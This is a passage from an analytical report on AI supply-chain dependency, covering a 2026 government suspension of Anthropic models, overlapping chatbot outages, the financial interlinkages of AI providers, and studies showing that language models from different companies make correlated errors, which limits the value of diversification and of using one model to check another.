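Security teams complained most. Two days after the order, more than 100 executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to the government that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, as saying that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers had similar tools. The suspension gave them less time to do this.

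There appear to be no public figures on how many customers switched to another model, or which one they chose. Anthropic's total revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters, so it had no lasting loss of business. But that total covers all its models, so it does not show what users did during the 19 days in June.

The easiest replacement was another Anthropic model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, confirms that Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have rebuilt their work around it, and most could return to the model they had used the week before. Anthropic could presumably also run older models on the machines that Fable 5 had used. Unlike a fault in a data centre, withdrawing a model lowers the quality of the service without reducing computing capacity.

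The June 2026 interruption was therefore a mild test of dependency. If the government had suspended Opus 4.8, which customers had built into their daily work, an equally long interruption would probably have done much more damage.

Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic found in its tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Yet Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, since the report covered only a few simple flaws, but Anthropic had an interest in making both. A security team that needed Mythos 5 for harder problems could not get an equivalent model from Anthropic or, if the company is right, from anyone else.

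A programmer using Opus 4.8 and a security team using Mythos 5 could both have had an HHI of 1, the highest possible concentration, yet only the security team lost its main tool in June. The programmer lost nothing.

Switching to another American company would not have removed the political risk. DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. If a European bank has contracts with both companies, the same government can restrict both. The bank could still have bought GPT-5.5, which was a good model but not the newest. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so using it would have exposed the bank to a different government.

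Federal agencies had already faced a broader loss in February 2026, when President Trump ordered them to stop using any of Anthropic's models after the company and the Pentagon failed to agree on contract terms. Anthropic had wanted the contract to exclude use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon also barred defence contractors from using the models for government work. These users could not switch to another Anthropic model, such as Opus 4.8, so they had to find another provider or do without.

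### Three chatbots fail on the same morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, all had outages within a few hours of each other. The times below are in Eastern Time and come from the companies' status pages and statements.

| Service | Start | End | Duration | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:23 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | 2 h 53 min | Infrastructure problem, without details |
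| Grok | 9:30 a.m. | 1:07 p.m. | 3 h 37 min | Outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 a.m. | 11:17 a.m. (fix in place) or 12:55 p.m. (incident closed) | 34 min or 2 h 12 min | Routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's incident to the end of Anthropic's. But an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that engineers had put a fix in place by 11:17. If ChatGPT worked normally from then on, the three outages overlapped for only 34 minutes. Some users of Google's Gemini also reported trouble, though Google had not confirmed a widespread fault.

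Claude and Grok failed seven minutes apart, possibly for the same reason. ITPro reported that Anthropic rents all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED.

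This is good circumstantial evidence for a shared data centre, but not proof. There is much less reason to link ChatGPT to Claude and Grok. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the available status reports do not establish a shared cloud or network failure.

If Memphis was the cause, Anthropic's other suppliers gave it only partial protection. The company's status page reported a partial outage with "elevated errors", so some requests were still getting through. In that case, a customer who had bought Claude as a backup for Grok had chosen two companies that shared a data centre.

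Two outages in 2025 clearly had shared causes. In one, on 20 October, a fault in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon database spread through the company's cloud region in northern Virginia and disrupted services for about 15 hours. The AI search company Perplexity and many other businesses went offline. For much of that time, customers could not start new machines in the region, although most of those already running kept working. Any backup plan that relied on starting replacements there failed along with the original service.

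On 18 November 2025 a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up internet traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. The file, which listed features for detecting automated visitors, grew to twice its normal size, exceeded a limit in Cloudflare's software and crashed it. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. The models themselves had no fault. A look-through index of clouds and chips would not have shown that ChatGPT and Claude shared this supplier, because Cloudflare stood between the users and the data centres.

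### How much does a short interruption matter?

The technical outages described here all ended within a day, and people went back to work. Grok's outage lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes, or 0.04% of a year. Many users can postpone their requests, which gives them some protection against an outage, much as an oil reserve does against a supply disruption. For example, an insurer loses very little if its letters have to wait until the afternoon.

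Clearing a backlog takes spare capacity, however. If an outage lasts a time T, and the provider can afterwards handle a fraction s more than its normal load, then:

time to clear the backlog = T / s

A provider with 10% spare capacity would need about 36 hours to clear the backlog from an outage like Grok's, and one with 50% would need about seven hours. After a 19-day stop, a provider with 10% spare capacity would need 190 days. These figures assume that users postpone all their tasks and still want them done later. In practice, users would give up on many tasks and do others by hand.

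Judging by the record so far, outages of a few hours are tolerable for most work and dangerous mainly where a task cannot wait, as in an emergency department. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted more than 120 times as long as Grok's outage, but an older model replaced Fable 5. In no published case have all of a leading provider's customers lost access to all its models for several weeks, so past outages are little guide to how users would cope with that.

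### When rivals cannot take the load

A failure stays local if other providers can absorb the displaced work. Suppose a provider with a share p of all work fails, each of its rivals can handle a fraction s more than usual, and a fraction f of the failed provider's customers try to switch at once. The rivals can serve everyone if:

f × p ≤ s × (1 − p)

The left side is the extra demand and the right side is the rivals' spare capacity. If all customers switch (f = 1), the spare capacity that rivals need rises quickly with the size of the failed provider:

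| Failed provider's share | Spare capacity rivals need |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |

The revenue estimates that include sales for Google put Anthropic's share between 28% and 49%. If work were divided in the same way as revenue, rivals would need between 39% and 96% more capacity than they normally use to take over Anthropic's. This is only a rough indication, because revenue is a poor guide to workload and companies do not publish how many machines they keep idle. But Anthropic has been paying high prices for computing power at short notice, which suggests that the industry does not have half its machines free.

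When a large provider fails, the effect on users depends on how its rivals handle requests beyond their capacity. Suppose three providers handle 40%, 30% and 30% of requests, and each can take on 20% more than usual. If the largest fails and all its users switch, the other two receive 100 requests for every 72 they can answer. If they reject the excess, 28% of requests go unanswered. If the excess overloads their systems, they may fail too, leaving all users without service. Limits on how many requests each customer can send therefore help prevent one provider's failure from spreading to the others.

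In this example, only 30% of the failed provider's customers can switch before the other providers are full. A firm with a well-tested backup may be safe today largely because most other firms have none. As more firms prepare to switch automatically, each backup becomes less reliable unless providers also add capacity.

There is little evidence that users displaced by an outage overload rival services. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* reported that during one outage that affected only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had small rises in traffic and mostly stayed stable. Many ChatGPT users probably waited for it to return. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported that ChatGPT was down for almost three hours one morning in June 2024, and that Claude and Perplexity also failed that morning for a shorter time. A rush of ChatGPT users could have caused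 those failures, but so could a shared fault.

In September 2026, according to ITPro, some users on X suspected that people leaving Claude and Grok had overwhelmed ChatGPT, whose problems began 80 minutes after Claude's. OpenAI attributed the problems to a routing error, which does not support this theory but does not rule out heavy traffic as a trigger.

### Why failures do not average out

With many suppliers, one might expect individual failures to matter little in total. If an economy has n industries of equal size, each with its own independent good and bad years, total output varies only 1/√n times as much as the output of one industry. For 100 industries that is a tenth. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in 2012 that the argument fails when a few industries supply far more of the economy than the rest. In a simple version of their model:

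volatility of total output = σ √(Σ vᵢ²)

Here σ is the volatility of a single industry, and vᵢ is industry i's influence on total output, including its influence through its customers and their customers. The influences add up to 1, so the sum under the root is an HHI. Its square root is Hirschman's original index, applied to influence instead of trade. If one of 100 industries has an influence of 30% and the other 99 share the rest equally, total output is 0.31 times as volatile as a single industry's output. That is about three times the ratio if all 100 had equal influence.

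An AI model that much of the economy used could be an industry of this kind. But Acemoglu and colleagues assume that producers can replace inputs fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under the same assumption, a 30% shortage of gas cut output by only 0.4% in the earlier German example. An industry's influence then depends on how much its customers spend on it, which implies that losing a cheap input hardly matters. That implication may be badly wrong for AI.

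### A cheap input can be the most dangerous one to lose

The rule about prices that Akimitsu applies to gallium follows from a producer's costs. The cost of one unit of a product is C = Σ pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ is the price of input i and xᵢ is the quantity used. If the price of one input rises slightly, the producer pays that increase on every unit of the input. It could also change its mix of inputs, but it was already using the cheapest mix, so a small change of mix saves almost nothing. This gives the rule, with θᵢ as the input's share of cost:

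∂ln C / ∂ln pᵢ = θᵢ, with θᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / C

The formula covers only price. As with gallium, a small θᵢ gives no protection if the producer cannot get the input at all.

A claims department might spend 2% of its budget on AI. If the price of AI doubles, the department's costs rise by at most 2%. If the AI stops and nothing can replace it, the staff, offices and software that the other 98% pays for may sit idle. In that case, each dollar spent on AI supports $50 of total spending. This is the worst case, and a department whose staff can still read claims themselves would lose much less.

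Studies of natural disasters suggest that customers suffer most when they cannot replace a supplier. Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat (2016) examined three decades of disasters in the United States and found that damage to suppliers caused large losses at their customers, concentrated among those that bought specific inputs, which other suppliers could not easily provide.

The 2011 earthquake in Japan had similar effects on a larger scale. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues estimated that it reduced Japan's economic growth the following year by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the reduction would have been 0.21 points, so more than half of the loss came through those links. Another study found that American subsidiaries of Japanese companies had little ability to replace Japanese parts with American ones.

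### A simulation of the car industry

*Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) tests how much the ease of finding substitutes matters. It uses a computer model of about 77,000 firms in the global car industry and the 197,000 supply relationships between them. Each simulation removes one or more firms and tracks the consequences week by week.

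A simulated customer that loses a supplier makes one attempt a week to replace it. The firms it asks can accept work only up to their free capacity. They serve existing partners first and choose among the remaining requests at random, with larger customers more likely to be chosen. A customer that runs out of attempts or candidates becomes disrupted itself. The model may then remove it from the network, so its own customers must look for a replacement.

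The researchers ran the model with two definitions of a substitute. Under the looser rule, any firm that shares at least one product with the failed supplier can replace it. So a maker of brakes and seats could replace a supplier of brakes and mirrors, even when the customer needs mirrors. Under this rule, the typical lost part has about 31,000 possible replacement suppliers. The stricter rule accepts only firms that make something similar to the lost part.

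When a major supplier failed, the stricter rule made the cascade four to five times larger. Rolf and colleagues found that the shape of the network largely determined which firms a failure could reach, while the availability of substitutes determined how many of those firms failed. An index based only on the network identified 20 of the 50 suppliers whose failure did the most damage in the simulations, and an index that added substitutability identified 32.

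The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers knew which product changed hands in only 6% of the relationships and had to estimate the rest. With other estimates and other definitions of a similar product, the cascade was between 1.2 and 18 times as large. The direction of the effect was the same in every variant. However, the ranking of suppliers comes from the same simulations that the index is meant to predict, so it doesn't test the index against real failures.

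No one seems to have run such a simulation for AI. A contingency plan that lists "another AI company" as the backup applies something like the looser rule. Under a stricter rule, a substitute would have to perform the task well, meet the user's security rules and work with the same software. Ticong lists login systems, technical compatibility, permissions and the transfer of context among the things that can go wrong when switching providers.

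The factor of four to five should not be applied to AI, because AI failures can spread and end much faster than those in the simulation. Car factories hold stocks of parts and need weeks to find a new supplier. An AI user has no stock, so it stops as soon as its provider does, but it can switch within seconds if it has prepared a second model.

### Banks as customers and lenders

*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), published by the European Central Bank (ECB) on 18 November 2026, analyses these dangers for finance. It considers both the AI that financial firms use and their exposure to other companies whose business is changing because of AI. It finds that firms using the same technology can share a risk even when they use it for different tasks. For example, a fault in one model could affect credit scores at one bank and fraud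 checks at another.

EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises evidence from surveys, data on banks and investment funds, and recent research. About 20% of EU companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, up roughly 6.5 percentage points from 2024. An index published by Anthropic shows a move towards automation, with Claude.ai completing tasks itself in 39% of task-related conversations in August 2025, up from 27% in January. A sizeable share of companies, most of them in information technology and finance, face opportunities and risks from AI, according to an exposure indicator built for the ECB research.

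These figures show how widely companies use AI, but not what a bank would lose in an outage. The growth of automation is the most relevant, because a bank that has stopped employing people to do a task has no manual substitute when the model fails. But conversations on Claude.ai are weak evidence of what happens inside banks. The ECB paper recommends both better data on the use of AI and stronger oversight of critical providers.

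Evidence that problems at outside suppliers affect banks is firmer. *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at a third party, and that malicious acts caused only a small share of the major ones. The one-in-five figure covers technology suppliers of every kind. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that supervisors have also asked banks what they would do if a cloud provider or data centre became unavailable at short notice.

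Banks also lend to the AI industry. At least one lender took the ECB's questions as a sign to be careful about financing data centres. A bank that lends to a data-centre company and runs its fraud checks in that company's data centres could lose both the fraud checks and the interest payments in the same week. Its technology department would record the first risk and its credit department the second, and neither would see the combined loss.

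### Failure through finance

An AI provider can also stop serving because it runs out of money. AI is a small part of most users' costs, so a higher price does them little harm. But computing power is one of a model developer's largest costs, and a higher price can turn a profit into a loss. Anthropic gave this as the main explanation for its results in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's stock-market filing discloses about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The total presumably includes its commitments to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. It equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. That comparison overstates the burden if sales keep growing, since quarterly revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier. If revenue tripled again and then stayed level, the commitments would equal a little over four years of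 sales. The risk depends on when each payment is due and which contracts Anthropic could cancel or renegotiate.

Under such contracts, a failure on either side can harm the other. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers, which also rent machines to other AI companies, would lose income they may have counted on when they borrowed to build new data centres. If a supplier failed to deliver, Anthropic would have less computing power to earn the money it needs for its other contracts. Large mutual commitments protect each company against being dropped by its partners, but they also make the companies' finances depend on one another.

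Some investment in AI returns to the investor as revenue. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a model developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud. The cloud company reports $8 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. An HHI calculated from sales would count that $8 billion like any other revenue. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to judge. It also describes AI finance as opaque, because companies own stakes in one another and have promised to buy from and finance one another.

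The ECB does not expect a fall in the value of AI-related assets to do much direct damage to euro area banks, because they have large reserves of capital and easily sold assets. It is more concerned about investment funds and other non-bank firms, whose losses could reach the banks indirectly. This assessment covers investment losses, so it does not show that customers would keep their AI service if a developer's value collapsed.

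A government order could also lead to a financial failure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it received the June directive, a few weeks after investors valued it at $965 billion. Bove observes that the risk of another shutdown could hinder those plans. A company with $895 billion in commitments depends on investors as well as customers, so even a suspension that cost it little revenue could have made it harder to raise more money.

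Bankruptcy would probably affect users differently from an outage or a government order. Administrators and creditors would have good reason to keep Claude running, because customers' payments would be the company's main income. They could do so only while those payments covered the daily cost of computing power or the cloud companies accepted a lower price. Customers would probably have weeks or months of warning, which they did not have in June, but they would all be looking for a replacement at the same time.

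## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Buying from several AI providers protects a user only if the providers fail at different times or on different tasks. A mistake shared by every model is harder to notice than an outage at a shared cloud provider, because the models keep answering. If all four of an insurer's models misread a policy clause in the same way, the insurer will settle claims under that clause wrongly whichever model it uses, and checking one model's answer against another's won't reveal the error.

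### How correlation limits diversification

Suppose four providers serve 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's users, the same split as the insurer's tasks in the earlier example. Each provider's model has a probability p of a particular fault, such as misreading that clause. Let Xᵢ be 1 if provider i's model has the fault and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the provider's share of users. The share of users affected is:

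L = Σ wᵢ Xᵢ

The average of L is p, however many providers there are. Diversification can only change how far L strays from that average, which its variance measures. Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p). If every pair of providers has a correlation of r (0 for unrelated faults, 1 for faults that always coincide), then:

Var(L) = p(1 − p) [Σ wᵢ² + r Σ wᵢwⱼ]

The second sum covers every pair of different providers, in both orders. The first sum is the HHI. Because the shares add up to 1, the second is 1 − HHI, so:

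Var(L) = p(1 − p) [r + (1 − r) HHI]

Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the limit correlation sets on diversification is a classical result from investment portfolio theory. The table gives the standard deviation of L (the square root of its variance) in percentage points when p is 5%.

| HHI | Equal-sized providers | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
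| 1.00 | 1 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 17.4 |
| Close to 0 | Countless | 0 | 11.9 | 16.9 |

Cutting the HHI from 0.30 to 0.10 triples the effective number of providers. If faults are unrelated, this reduces the standard deviation from 11.9 to 6.9 points. If their correlation is 0.6, the reduction is only from 18.5 to 17.4 points. A competition authority could therefore make the market much less concentrated and still leave users almost as exposed to a shared fault as before.

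### How often models agree when both are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of shared mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public ranking of models run at Stanford, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a similar ranking on the website HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

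When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, matched on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

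When two models are both wrong, they can easily pick the same answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would tend to fall for the same trick question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

On HuggingFace, coming from the same company raised agreement between two models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points, while each standard deviation of extra accuracy in one of the models added more than 5. The most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they had different makers and designs.

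Models' mistakes can become more similar and still do less harm if they also become rarer. For example, if better models reduce the chance of a fault from 20% to 5% while the correlation between providers' faults rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the average affected share also falls from 20% to 5%. With an HHI of 0.30, the standard deviation of that share falls from 28.6 to 18.5 percentage points.

### Agreement is not correlation

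An agreement rate of 60% does not mean that r is 0.6. If two models have the same error rate p, and both are wrong on a share q of the questions, then:

r = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

This formula uses only whether each model got a question wrong, not which wrong answer it gave. If two models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10. If they give the same wrong answer to six of those 10, their agreement rate is 60% even though r is zero. If they are instead wrong on the same 100 questions but give different wrong answers every time, r is 1 and the agreement rate is zero.

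In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) combine the two quantities by multiplying the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is by the chance that they then give the same wrong answer. With an r of 0.4, both models in the example would be wrong on 46 questions, and at least one would be wrong on 154. If they gave the same wrong answer to 60% of those 46, they would share a wrong answer on 18% of the 154.

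An insurer that sends each claim to one model needs to know r, because any wrong answer does damage. An insurer that has a second model check the first also needs to know the agreement rate, because two different wrong answers alert staff to a problem, while two identical ones look like confirmation.

### Correlations between current models

Several studies from 2026 report r directly. Chen tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then larger groups of up to 67 models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors six frontier models made when judging which of two answers was better. The last column uses the variance formula to give the number of equal-sized, unrelated providers that would produce the same variance as the four providers with an HHI of 0.30. This number is 1 / [r + (1 − r) HHI].

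| Test | Models compared | r | Equivalent unrelated providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, for comparison | None | 0 | 3.3 |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| Hard questions from many subjects | 15, pairs from different providers | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| Judging pairs of answers | 6, pairs from different providers | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| Easier questions and mathematics | 15, pairs from different providers | 0.46 | 1.6 |
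| Mathematics | 67 | 0.53 | 1.5 |

Using four providers instead of one reduces the standard deviation by 31% at the lowest of these correlations and by 18% at the highest. If the errors were unrelated, the reduction would be 45%. Using several companies therefore helps, but users get between two-fifths and two-thirds of the benefit they would expect from independent suppliers.

Studies of numerical answers tend to find higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The study compares this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

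A faulty answer key has a similar effect in the other tests, since it marks every good model wrong at once. These correlations may therefore somewhat overstate how often models share real mistakes. But the tests ask questions that experts can mark, and they include few of the cases that worry an insurer most, where an unusual event makes all its models wrong in a way nobody has prepared for.

Some pairs of models differ much more than the averages suggest. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated from what 62 tasks required. Within a group of eight models, the deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for question difficulty. The correlation between that group and the models that did better was below 0.20. The number of contracts a buyer has therefore doesn't show how similar its suppliers' models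 are.

### Is a different company enough?

Models from the same company are at most slightly more similar in their mistakes than models from different companies. In Chen's easier test, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. In the harder test, the gap was only 0.02. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found almost no gap, with correlations of 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges and 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies.

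Models from different companies can make more similar errors than models from the same company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that Google's Gemma model and a large Qwen model from Alibaba had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The result was the opposite of the study's hypothesis, which was that a checker from another model family would share fewer errors with the original. The study compared too few models to show how common this is.

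Asking a different model is still much better than asking the same one again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. The correlation between the errors in two answers was 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Chen found a similar gap, and using three different models of similar quality gave accuracy about 2.7 percentage points higher than three tries with the best one.

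Adding a different model can reduce accuracy if it is weaker than the others. When Chen combined models without regard to their accuracy, the majority vote of three was less accurate on average than the best of them, by 10 percentage points on the hard questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, frontier judges and weaker open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but adding the weaker judges did not always make the majority more accurate. A supplier can differ from the others because it makes mistakes they no longer make. If a user moves a tenth of its work from providers with a 5% chance of a fault to one with a 15% chance, the average share of its work affected rises from 5% to 6%.

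### When every model is wrong

A user with four providers may care less about the standard deviation than about the chance that all four fail together. If each provider fails 5% of the time and their failures are unrelated, that happens about six times in a million. If r is instead 0.6 because no model can do certain tasks, and failures on all other tasks are unrelated, it happens about 3% of the time.

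That figure depends on the cause of the correlation, and Chen proves that one cannot identify the cause from pairwise correlations. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In one arrangement, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are. In another, either none is wrong or exactly two are. Each arrangement has four possible outcomes, all equally likely. Every pair of models has a correlation of zero in both, but all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in the first and never in the second.

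All 67 of Chen's models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the errors of pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1%. The gap grew as Chen added more models, so pairwise figures understate the risk of shared failure most for the users who have diversified most. The 17 problems are a small sample, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them.

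Whether models make the same mistakes also depends on the form of the question. The models never all missed the same multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model got the same 10 wrong. Few business tasks are multiple choice, so multiple-choice tests probably make a group of providers look safer than it is.

A majority vote among models can be wrong even when one of them is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, so the majority often outvoted the model that was right.

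### Can one model check another?

AI developers and their customers often use one model to grade the work of another, because people are slow and expensive. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models that resemble them. To do so they needed a measure of similarity that accurate models would not inflate merely by both being right. Their measure is:

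κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two unrelated models that are each 80% accurate on questions with four options agree 65.3% of the time. If the two actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. Unlike r, κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

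Nine AI models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Models more similar to a judge also tended to be more accurate, so the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained statistically significant for every judge.

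In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta. The Llama model was more accurate, getting 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

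Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. The models they tested are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a similar pattern in 2026. Six equally weighted frontier judges with an average correlation of 0.44 provide about as much evidence as 1.9 uncorrelated judges (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44)).

### Monoculture in hiring

Economists and computer scientists studied shared algorithms before chatbots were common. They borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every farm grows the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate for each employer and never breaks down.

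In an invented example, two firms each want to hire the one outstanding candidate in a town. A screening tool misses this person 10% of the time, and when it does, every firm using it misses them too. A firm's own reviewer misses the person 20% of the time, independently of anyone else. The firms choose in random order, and the candidate accepts the first offer. The table shows the first firm's chance of hiring the candidate.

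| | Second firm uses the tool | Second firm uses its own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First firm uses the tool | 45% | 54% |
| First firm uses its own reviewer | 44% | 48% |

Each firm does better with the tool whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 48% if both had used their own reviewers. The candidate is left without a job 10% of the time instead of 4%.

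*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies cases in which the same people, such as applicants, get a bad result from every decision-maker. It calls this "outcome homogenization." In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably increased outcome homogenization, but building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with language models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, compared with the 75% who would get none if all firms used the same model. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor candidates, so not every exclusion was necessarily a mistake.

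The same researchers found a benefit of monoculture when each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone only about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose models at random. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate.

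Later theory has weakened the case against monoculture in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of welfare in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the danger to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest if firms are free to refuse the shared tool. In its simulations, firms did best when they all used one tool that combined several algorithms. They did almost as well with separate algorithms, and less well when they all used a single ordinary algorithm.

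These results concern average quality in a market that works normally. A combined tool can match the separate algorithms on average and still expose every firm to a fault in the tool. Combining models also helps less if they share most of their mistakes, as the Colombian law test shows.

### Why insurers care

Insurers have a direct interest in r, because they make money by pooling risks that do not all occur at once. Suppose 1,000 equally large customers each have a 5% chance of an AI-related claim in a year. If the claims are unrelated, the share of customers who claim has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the correlation between customers' claims is 0.1, the standard deviation is 6.9 points, ten times as large, and signing up another 1,000 customers would hardly reduce it.

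Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen studied this problem in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. The university's summary, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that AI systems which look independent can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across businesses and whole industries. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the study distinguishes concentration risk, which comes from common suppliers, from correlation risk, which comes from systems that respond or fail in similar ways. With correlation risk, two companies using different AI products can make the same bad decision even when every supplier is working normally.

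The study is based on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. It is good evidence that people who price risks for a living take shared mistakes seriously, but they had no more data on actual losses than anyone else. The study recommends mapping the models, data sources and infrastructure behind each business process. Such a map would show common suppliers, but a company also has to test the models to find out whether they make the same mistakes.

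### Measuring disparity from behaviour

Such tests could supply the disparity values that the Rao-Stirling index needs for each pair of suppliers. If the disparity between two providers is 1 minus the correlation of their errors, and Δ is the Rao-Stirling index with each pair counted in both directions, the variance formula becomes:

Var(L) = p(1 − p) (1 − Δ)

This holds even if the correlation differs from pair to pair, as long as every model has the same error rate. A higher index then means a smaller spread in the share of users affected. In the earlier example, where all the insurer's providers had a disparity of 0.4, r is 0.6. No published index of AI dependency appears to use error correlations in this way.

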